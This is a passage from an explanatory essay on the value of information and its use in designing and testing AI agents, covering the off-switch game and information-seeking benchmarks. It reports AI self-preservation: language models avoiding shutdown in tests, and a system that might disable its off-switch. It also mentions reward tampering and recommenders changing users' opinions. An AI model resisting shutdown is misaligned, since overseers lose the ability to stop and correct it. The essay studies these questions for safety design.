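Some purchases could also have been mistakes, so Bennett and colleagues compared two models of the first group's choices, both allowing for random error. In one, people valued information only for its use. The other added a penalty for time spent in uncertainty, and it fitted 37 of the 40 participants better. It also did better overall when the researchers left out the rounds with free information. The second experiment varied the speed of the cards, and people chose the informative set more often when the cards turned over faster. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a desire for information would predict the same choices as a dislike of uncertainty.

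People will accept physical pain, as well as a small loss of money, for information they cannot use. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, offered 40 participants the chance to learn how much they had won on a coin flip in exchange for painful heat on the forearm. They received the winnings either way. Participants accepted less often as the pain increased, but they still accepted the highest level nearly half the times it was offered. They were also more willing when the two possible prizes were further apart, although the information was equally useless in every round.

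This is a real taste for information, which the theorem doesn't predict, so we would need some other reason to expect it in an artificial agent. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would surely have human-like emotions and desires, such as a love of novelty.

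A taste for information can still be useful. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it may help in natural settings, where it can be too hard to work out what a piece of information is worth. It could also help the firm that never buys its first 60% test because it values each test separately. A manager who enjoys finding things out might buy that test anyway and then buy the later ones that are worth their price.

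### Premises that restore part of the conclusion

An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake may still gather a lot of it if it has many decisions ahead. Suppose a firm can pay 5 to learn a supplier's fault rate, and knowing the rate would improve one in a hundred of its decisions, gaining it 40 each time. For a single decision, the knowledge is worth 0.4 on average, so the firm shouldn't buy it. For 13 decisions it is worth 5.2, which is more than it costs, and for 1,000 it is worth 400. These totals assume that the fault rate stays the same and that the firm remembers it and cares about the later decisions.

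Uncertainty about *which* decisions will come up also strengthens the case for acquiring knowledge early, though less than it might seem. If the firm can look up the fault rate for 5 whenever a decision depends on it, it should wait, because the need may never arise. Buying early makes sense if the information will be more expensive later, or if the decision will leave no time to look it up. When information is easy to get, each lookup is easier to justify, but the agent has less reason to store up knowledge in advance. Bostrom's agent with reliable experts on call is in this position.

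The main reason to take Bostrom's special case seriously is that high stakes multiply the value of any fact that could change a choice. An agent that could shape the whole future according to its preferences would face a vast number of connected decisions, gain enormously from getting them right, and have little idea at the start of which facts it would need. For most goals, such an agent would have good reason to learn physics and how the people around it were likely to react. That reason comes from its situation, so an equally intelligent agent with one small job would not share it.

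### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent with a small, finite goal can still investigate endlessly. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications, and then to check repeatedly that it made no mistake. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other act has higher expected utility.

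As a numerical example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent initially believes there is a 1% chance of an error. Each check finds any error with probability 0.9, independently of earlier checks, and never raises a false alarm. The agent can fix any error it finds.

| Check | Probability of an error beforehand | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | about 0.001 | about 0.0009 |
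| 3 | about 0.0001 | about 0.00009 |
| 4 | about 0.00001 | about 0.000009 |

The value of another check never reaches zero, so if checks cost nothing, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each check costs 0.0001, it stops after two, and if each costs a billionth, it stops after seven. Cutting the cost by a factor of ten adds only about one check. The claim that the agent keeps checking forever therefore depends on the cost being exactly zero, or on the agent having nothing else to do that it values even slightly.

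Bostrom's case is more coherent than it first appears. The agent has already made its paperclips, so it loses nothing by continuing to check, unlike the firm that tests forever and never ships.

It also depends on the checks being independent. If the agent recounts with the same faulty camera, it will repeat the same mistake, and once it has ruled out every error the camera could reveal, another recount has no value. To keep gaining, it needs new kinds of checks, such as a second camera or a better theory of how cameras fail. A modest goal could therefore lead the agent to seek a large amount of resources, which is the outcome that worries Bostrom. But the agent only wants to be surer of one fact, so it would ignore even free information that had no bearing on its paperclips.

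### What training produces

Line 3 of the argument assumes that a capable agent acts on its reasons as the theorem's ideal agent does, by maximizing expected utility. Tarsney makes the same assumption and calls it substantive. Some people argue that any sufficiently optimized agent will maximize expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will suffer sure losses that optimization would remove. Tarsney is skeptical of those arguments.

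Thorstad objects to getting predictions by counting goals. Most ways of rearranging an agent's values may make some act attractive, but that doesn't tell us how likely the agent was to end up with those values. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but he was never likely to become that person. That likelihood depends on how an agent learns and what it learns from. The same objection applies to the percentages for random goals above. They measure how much the theorem implies when we know nothing about an agent, but we usually know something about an agent that a company has trained for a purpose.

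Training can produce information-seeking even when it doesn't directly reward it. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes agents trained only to maximize reward, with no bonus for exploring. They still gathered information when three conditions held: the same task came up repeatedly, the agents had memory, and training connected early information-gathering with much later rewards. These conditions are close to the premises that made the supplier's fault rate worth buying. Removing either the repetition or the memory eliminated the behavior. In some settings it persisted without the third condition, which suggests that training can also produce it in another way.

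This is better evidence about trained agents than the theorem can provide. It also makes the prediction that an AI system will seek knowledge depend on conditions we can check: whether its training rewarded it for finding things out, whether it can remember what it finds, and whether it will face the same kind of problem again. Experiments on existing AI agents can then test whether they seek information when it would help.

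## Using the theorem to design AI agents that ask or defer

We can't use the theorem to predict which facts an agent will look for if we don't know its goals. But developers have some control over an AI system's goals and what it can observe, and they can try to design both so that checking with a person is the system's best option.

### The off-switch game

An AI system with a fixed goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggest making the system uncertain about its goal. Their system tries to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It is considering an action with utility U for that person, and it has three options:

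- act at once, for a utility of U
- switch itself off, for a utility of 0
- propose the action and wait, for a utility of U if the person allows it and 0 if the person switches the system off

A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the system off if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without waiting, the system can get at most the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. By Good's lemma, waiting can't be worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with the value-of-information theorem, since the person's decision is evidence of whether U is positive. The system gains by waiting whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative, however confident it is.

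This works only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch, it would be as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, and waiting would never be better than both other options.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every utility for Alice from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

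| Rob's range for Alice's utility | Book now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and asking is still slightly better. But if the time and annoyance of answering lowered Alice's utility by more than 0.5, Rob should book without asking.

### A 1.3% chance of mishearing

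Neth gives two reasons why Rob might not ask. First, Rob may not value learning, because it follows a risk-weighted rule, has imprecise probabilities, or isn't certain that it will conditionalize. The second reason applies even if Rob satisfies every premise of Good's theorem.

Suppose Rob has the beliefs in the second row, and there is a probability ε that it will take Alice's yes for a no, or her no for a yes. If it asks and then does what it hears, it expects

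(0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45) − (0.1 × ε × 5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so asking is worse if ε is above about 1.2%. With a 1.3% chance of mishearing, asking is worth 39.97, so Rob books without asking.

The theorem still holds. It assumes that the agent can choose freely after looking, but asking in this game binds Rob to the answer, so Rob can't book after hearing a no.

If Rob could choose freely, it would ignore a no. After hearing one, it would think there was still an 11% chance that Alice really wanted the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't, so Rob would book. Since it would book whatever it heard, listening would be worth zero. Likewise, the firm's 60% test would do harm only if the firm had to follow the result.

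A designer must therefore either bind Rob to the answer, in which case Rob may not ask, or leave the answer non-binding, in which case Rob will be willing to listen but may disregard a no.

### How much error the agent can tolerate

Let G be the expected gain from bookings Alice wants (the probability of such a booking times its average gain), and let L be the expected loss from bookings she doesn't want. If Rob would otherwise book, it should ask only if ε is below L/(L + G). In the second row, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. In the first row, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob would ask unless it expected to mishear more than about 31% of the time.

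Rob stops asking when it thinks there is little to lose. If it had the beliefs in the second row, but thought Alice would lose 1,000 in one in ten of the bad cases, it would tolerate an error rate of about 20%.

The value of asking also depends on which answers are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>). The larger β is, the more mistakes the person makes. If β is 5, Alice answers wrongly 27% of the time about a hotel that is worth 5 to her, but almost never about one that is worth 45. With Rob's second set of beliefs, about 6% of her answers are wrong, but asking is still worth 40.2. Neth's threshold is as low as 1.2% partly because, in that example, errors are just as likely when a lot is at stake as when little is.

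Neth points out that any chance of human error is enough to make Rob not defer, if Rob is confident enough to begin with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers all possible beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the system's choice depends on just five statistics.

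We could therefore say that Rob is right not to ask when its information about Alice is better than her answer. Neth replies that not asking is fine if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a person's utilities correctly. If answers can mislead the system, designers have to give it the right beliefs about those utilities instead, which may be just as hard.

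This seems right, but under the formula, a system that badly underestimates L will treat its plan as safe and asking as pointless. In another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A system confident that people wouldn't mind would be least likely to ask, even though this is when asking matters most.

Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is more likely to wait but less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that the person is the only source of information about U in their game. With another source, the system might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

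### Lies, indecision and strict priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes a version of the game in which the system learns a person's utilities from choices the person reports. It proves that the person has no incentive to lie, which partly answers Neth's worry that people might mislead a system strategically. The proof doesn't address mishearing or self-deception. If the person is not fully rational, the system stays under supervision only if it represents uncertainty about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that leave this uncertainty out.

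Benavoli and colleagues also point out that people who have to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and the system will then treat them as irrational. Designers could remove this source of error by letting people answer that they can't choose.

Their solution to the shutdown problem goes further. It gives shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying one. Rob would then accept a no even if it thought it had probably misheard. But this doesn't require Rob to wait for an answer, so the designer would also seem to need a rule that makes it ask.

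Such rules can reduce an agent's performance. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing solutions do so substantially, and that the case for needing them rests on undefended assumptions. Rob would lose little by always asking. With a 2% chance of mishearing, its expected utility would fall from 40 to 39.68. That loss seems worth accepting as a safeguard for anyone who doubts Rob's beliefs about Alice, though it wouldn't be if Rob had to ask about thousands of trivial choices.

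Thorstad also describes tests of whether real systems accept shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rates to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. Whether these models deferred depended heavily on the wording of their instructions, which has no role in the off-switch game.

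### When the system knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

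| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though it and the user want the same thing, the user is perfectly rational, and there are no communication errors.

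The assistant can fix this by telling the user what it has observed. If it can report whether the code is old or new, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

Giving the assistant or the user more information, or letting them exchange more messages, can make the assistant ask less often. It never lowers the best average payoff they can achieve together, which is a version of the theorem for two agents with a shared goal. In one variant of the example, letting the user see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. The payoff guarantee itself fails if the user doesn't consider what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. A designer who wants a system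 to defer therefore can't assume that better information will make it do so.

### A test that needs only a diagram

Before working out any numbers, a designer can check whether an observation could have value. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with a *causal influence diagram*. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent sees the arrow's source before deciding.

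The firm's diagram has four items: the fault, the test result, the decision and the payoff. The fault affects the test result and the payoff, the decision affects the payoff, and the firm sees the test result before it decides. To test an observation that the decision doesn't affect:

1. Draw an arrow from the observation to the decision.
2. Find every path from the observation to a payoff that the decision affects, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
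3. Check whether each path is blocked, treating the decision and everything else the agent sees as known.
4. If every path is blocked, the observation is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If any path is open, the observation has a positive value for some probabilities and payoffs.

A known item blocks a path unless the path's arrows on both sides of it point into it. If both arrows do point into an item, it blocks the path only when neither it nor anything it affects is known. These rules are called *d-separation*.

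They explain the earlier case of a laboratory that reports its result as A or B and sells an envelope containing the key to the letters. The fault and the key both affect which letter the laboratory reports.

| What the firm already sees | New observation | Path to the payoff | Could it have value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Test result | Result ← fault → payoff, open | Yes |
| Test result | A memo repeating the result | Memo ← result ← fault → payoff, blocked at the result | No |
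| Nothing | Key | Key → letter ← fault → payoff, blocked at the letter | No |
| Letter | Key | Key → letter ← fault → payoff, open | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that predicts university applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. Knowing the high school can therefore improve the system's predictions, but knowing gender can't. A further test shows that the predictions may depend on race, even though race is not an input, because the high school carries information about it. Removing the high school from the inputs removes that dependence.

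They also extend the method to cover what an agent would benefit from controlling, not just knowing. For example, a system that recommends posts may gain clicks by changing users' opinions. Other researchers have used these diagrams to study whether AI systems would tamper with their rewards or let people redirect them. Carey and Everitt (2023), cited by Garber and colleagues, use such models to define obedience and related properties, and to find when particular algorithms have them.

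The test's weakness is in step 4, where an open path means only that an observation would be valuable for *some* probabilities and payoffs. The firm's 60% test passes, although it is worth nothing to the firm, and so does the laboratory's letter without the key. The test also covers only one decision at a time and depends on an accurate diagram. It is most useful for ruling out observations. For example, if Rob could learn Alice's preferences perfectly from another source, that source would block the path from her answer to the payoff, and Rob would have no reason to ask her.

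### Language models that price their questions

Dong and colleagues have a language model decide whether to ask a user something by doing the same seven-step calculation as for the firm's test, using its own probability estimates. At each turn, the model writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no. For each answer, it estimates how likely that answer is and re-estimates what the user might want given that answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the cost of asking. If no question is worth more than its cost, the model acts.

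Dong and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on three tasks. The first was the earlier guessing task, with 100 possible animals and 15 possible diseases, and a reward of 1 for an animal and 10 for a disease. The medical cases came from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the second task, the model saw a user's last five flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The third was online shopping where the request was missing details.

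They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it thought it necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. These are GPT-4.1's scores on the guessing task. Each score is the total for ten animals and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for the questions asked. The scores for a fixed number of questions and for a confidence threshold are the best of several settings.

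| Method | Each question costs 0.01 | Each question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model told to ask when needed | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

An advantage of the value-of-information method is that it doesn't have to be tuned for each task and cost. Two examples show how it responds to the stakes. In a medical diagnosis task, the model with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method estimated the value of another question at 0.70, far above its cost of 0.05, and continued to the correct diagnosis, constipation. In an animal-guessing task, the value-of-information method stopped at the right answer after eight questions, while the confidence method took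 17.

The advantage is smaller elsewhere. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the method scored 0.35 on flights, against 0.32 for the best alternative, and tied with the confidence threshold on shopping. On the guessing task at that cost, always asking the maximum number of questions did slightly better than the method. The method asked about 12 questions per animal and got 76% right, while asking 20 got 87% right. The extra accuracy was worth 0.11 per animal, more than the 0.08 cost of the extra questions.

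We should expect an agent that values one question at a time to stop asking too early, like the firm that never buys its first 60% test. Looking several questions ahead would help, but the number of possible conversations to simulate grows quickly.

Inaccurate probabilities could also explain it, since a language model's successive estimates need not have the martingale property. The method can therefore assign a positive value to a useless question or a negative value to a useful free question. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases.

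A separate comparison with Gemini shows that this can also lead to asking too much. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 1.36 higher than the best alternative, but with a penalty of 0.10 it scored 0.90 lower. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should expect to score at least 0, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

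### Agents that refine their own values

All these designs assume the person has settled preferences to discover. Alice may not know what she wants from a hotel until she thinks about it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves a counterpart to Good's theorem for agents who are unsure of their own values.

Such an agent divides its best available act into two more specific versions. Suppose the firm realizes that "ship" could mean shipping with or without a warranty. It thinks one version is worth 60 and the other 20, but doesn't yet know which is which. Shipping without specifying is worth the average, 40. If the firm first works out which version it prefers, it gets 60.

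The theorem requires that the agent's present valuation equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection, which is a reflection principle for values. It also requires some chance that the two versions will differ in value. Under these conditions, refining has a strictly positive expected value if it costs nothing, whereas free information may be worth zero. This is because refining gives the agent new options, while Good's theorem keeps the options fixed.

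This result extends to some strategic situations in which free information can do harm. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total payoff is always zero. If one player in a two-player zero-sum game refines an act, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero, because the players may discover a version of the act that both prefer. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. A related bargaining theorem shows that both parties can expect to gain when they may care about different parts of what they are dividing.

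The result for zero-sum games concerns the players' total payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who refines will benefit. It also assumes that refining might reveal a shared interest, which excludes games such as chess and poker. And the argument depends heavily on the reflection principle, as it does for beliefs. An agent could satisfy the principle by mistake when a manipulator was about to change its values, and would then expect to gain from the change.

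## Testing whether AI agents seek the information their decisions need

An AI agent that sought information as the theorem describes would behave in four ways that an experimenter can check:

- It would ask about facts that could change what it does.
- If questions were limited or costly, it would not spend them on facts that couldn't.
- It would ask less as the price of an answer rose, and more as the stakes rose.
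- It would revise its probabilities coherently, because Good's proof assumes that the agent conditionalizes on what it learns.

A test that scores only the final answer measures none of these. An agent may do well because it guessed right, or because someone rejected its first attempt and told it what was wrong.

### Planning with facts missing

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. In one task, the agent has to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles. It has a short request, optimization software and a set of outdated records. An operator knows some facts missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40. The agent can question the operator, who may send up to 15 messages, before it submits a plan. Asking questions doesn't lower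 the agent's score. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

Some of the hidden facts change the best plan. Others, which Tang and colleagues call twins, have the same form but don't change it. One twin, for example, is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without this deadline. An agent that asks only about what matters should learn more of the facts that change the plan than of the twins.

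The table gives the results for four models. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were infeasible | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told everything | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
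| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible. So most of the loss comes from facts they failed to find out, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had trouble solving the larger problems. On 17 of those larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

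Tang and colleagues score the first plan because later ones benefit from feedback. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised rejected plans up to twice. How much a rejection helps depends on who gives it. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model in the same role left it out only 7% of the time, so they built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies and used it for the main results.

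### How the benchmark values a fact

Let θ be the planning problem without a certain hidden fact, θ′ the same problem with it, and ℓ(x, θ) the loss of plan *x* in problem θ. The benchmark values the fact at

Δ = min<sub>x</sub> max{ℓ(x, θ), ℓ(x, θ′)}

This is the *minimax regret*, the larger of the safest plan's two losses, where the safest plan is the one whose larger loss is smallest. An agent that doesn't know the fact risks losing at least this much whichever plan it picks. The minimax regret is zero if one plan is best either way.

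Unlike minimax regret, the value of information depends on probabilities. In the example of the firm and its batch, regret can be measured in payoffs instead of fractions. Shipping falls 200 short of the best act if the batch is faulty, and holding back falls 100 short if it is sound, so the minimax regret is 100 however unlikely a fault is. But the value of finding out is 40 if a fault has probability 0.2, and only 0.2 if it has probability 0.001. So an agent that expects the records to be right about vehicle 1 could reasonably ask about something else first, even if the regret for vehicle 1 is large.

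Both measures assign no value to a fact if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, even if the fact is bad news. In a task about blending candy, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup were still what the records show, but the best blend would be the same, so learning the new price is worth nothing once the agent knows the other facts. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend, and has a regret of 0.093.

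A fact's worth can depend on what else the agent knows, as with the laboratory's letter and its key. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides causes zero regret if the agent knows only the records, but a regret of 0.141 if it knows all the other hidden facts. Tang and colleagues calculate the regret in both situations, and for every twin it is zero in both.

Twins are a flawed test of an agent's questions because a fact can turn out to be worthless even when it was reasonable to ask about it. The return time of vehicle 2 is worthless because it happens to be 10:40. An agent that hasn't asked doesn't know this, and a much earlier time might have changed the plan. A good planner can sometimes tell in advance that no likely answer would matter, for instance if vehicle 2 has hours to spare, but not always. The small gap between useful facts and twins is therefore weaker evidence of bad questioning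 than it appears.

The questions that models didn't ask are stronger evidence. On eight tasks that the benchmark classes as hard, GPT-6.1 Sol asked only 4.8 questions on average, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.67. Its loss on the same tasks was zero when it knew all the facts, so the free information it didn't ask for would have changed its plans.

### Finding the one fact that matters

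*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids the problem with twins by giving models puzzles that lack exactly one necessary fact. The model gets a list of questions and has to pick one whose answer would make the puzzle solvable. The list averages about 38 questions for the logic puzzles and about 46 for the planning puzzles.

The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of grade-school math problems. The highest score on logic was 50%, by o1-preview, and the highest on planning was 47%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning.

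These models could often solve a puzzle once it was complete. When Li and colleagues counted only the planning puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, the best score for choosing the question rose to only 54%. For logic puzzles, this restriction made almost no difference. In a separate test, models could reply "not sure" when a puzzle lacked a fact. About 42% of the planning puzzles lacked one, but three leading models replied "not sure" to only 0.7% to 4.6% of them.

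Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The gap between solving problems and asking for missing information has persisted, however. GPT-6.1 Sol plans almost perfectly when it is given every fact it needs, but still fails to collect those facts itself.

*InteractComp* (2025) reports a similar gap. It tested 17 models on ambiguous questions, letting them search the web and ask the user for clarification. The best model got 13.73% right, compared with 71.50% when it had the full context from the start. Forcing the models to ask raised their scores sharply. Over 15 months, search performance improved sevenfold, while the ability to resolve ambiguity by asking stagnated.

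### Information with a price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests how a small model, Qwen3-8B, seeks information when looking reduces the prize. One of three boxes contains a prize of 1. The model can guess a box or look inside one, but each look multiplies the eventual prize by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the boxes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of containing the prize. If each look multiplies the prize by 0.9, looking until the model is certain gives an expected prize of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing immediately. If each look multiplies it by 0.3, the model should guess immediately.

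| | Followed the reference strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Told the probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Told the probabilities, without reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Not told, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Reference strategy | 100% | 0.649 |

Ding and colleagues emphasize the rise from 23% to 94% when the model learns the probabilities. No agent could reliably follow the strategy without them, so the 23% isn't a sign of poor judgment. Comparing the first two rows is more informative, because it shows that even a small model can weigh a price correctly if it has the numbers and time to reason.

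Outside the game, a model usually has to supply the numbers itself. In another of their experiments, the model could answer a factual question from memory or pay to look it up. Its stated confidence was badly wrong, with an average calibration error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the model corrected confidence figures made its lookups respond much more to the price, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

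Training on rewards that include the cost doesn't always fix this. In a third experiment, the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could check the format first, at a cost, or run its code and risk getting the format wrong. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior), the model always checked before running any code, however high the cost of checking. When the training also supplied estimated probabilities for each format, the model sometimes ran its code first, depending on the costs.

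Agents can also fail by continuing to search a source that has stopped being useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. In some runs the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately would also have been a mistake. Agents had to answer within eight actions.

When the tool never recovered, the models whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded rated its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, then chose to answer only one of those questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

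Three smaller models were told that each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but they still waited until their last action to stop, even when the evidence warranted stopping earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead answered almost every question, whatever the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have applied.

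Shopping agents can also stop far too early. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol searched a store with 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest tasks, it bought an acceptable product from the first page when a better one appeared later in the results. Stopping early makes sense if the first page is a fair sample, but whoever controls the ranking can exploit an agent that does so.

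Training can help agents decide when to stop gathering information in some settings. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which an agent pays to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. The untrained model found an option worth 93.29 early on but inspected all 14, paying 134 for a net loss of 40.71. After training, the model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and chose the same option, for a net gain of 66.29. This is only one pair of runs, so it doesn't show how common the improvement is.

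### Whether models update coherently

An agent that misinterprets new information may be right not to seek it, so a full test must also check how the agent updates its beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invent protein types with made-up names and tell a model how likely each type is to produce each experimental result. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and reports a probability for each type. Because the researchers specified every probability, they can calculate what the model should report if it updates by conditionalization.

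Without reasoning, all five tested models updated their beliefs badly. By the end, they gave the correct type at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. On a harder version that needs numerical simulation, models sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal agent once it could run code.

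Filbry and colleagues also asked models about related future events and checked whether the answers broke the laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the 30 sets of answers broke these laws in almost every comparison. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that decides what to find out in one conversation and acts on it in another may therefore use different probabilities in each.

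Other tests look for violations of the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's starting probability predicts the *change* in that probability after the model reasons or sees evidence. For an agent with the property, the expected change is zero whatever the starting probability. If high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the model is entrenching its first opinion. Passing this test isn't enough, because the moody inspector would also pass, since the inspector's random swings cancel out.

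*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates with those Bayes's rule requires, and finds that the correlation is higher for larger and more capable models in five model families. A correlation can't show whether the updates are the right size, since a model that always updated by half the required amount would still have a perfect correlation.

These results suggest that current reasoning models can do the arithmetic of conditionalization when they are given the probabilities. Ask2Decide doesn't provide those probabilities, so the agent has to estimate for itself how likely the records are to be wrong, and doing the arithmetic correctly won't fix a bad estimate.

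### Evidence in an unusable form

An agent may also have the information it needs, but in a form it can't easily use. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) discuss *epistemic actions*, which improve the basis for a decision without directly advancing the task. They distinguish three kinds. An agent can acquire missing evidence, as when it turns a whole Rubik's Cube to see another side. It can transform evidence whose form hides what matters, by sorting a list or drawing a diagram of facts it already has. It can also probe, which means creating a new comparison, for example by running a controlled experiment.

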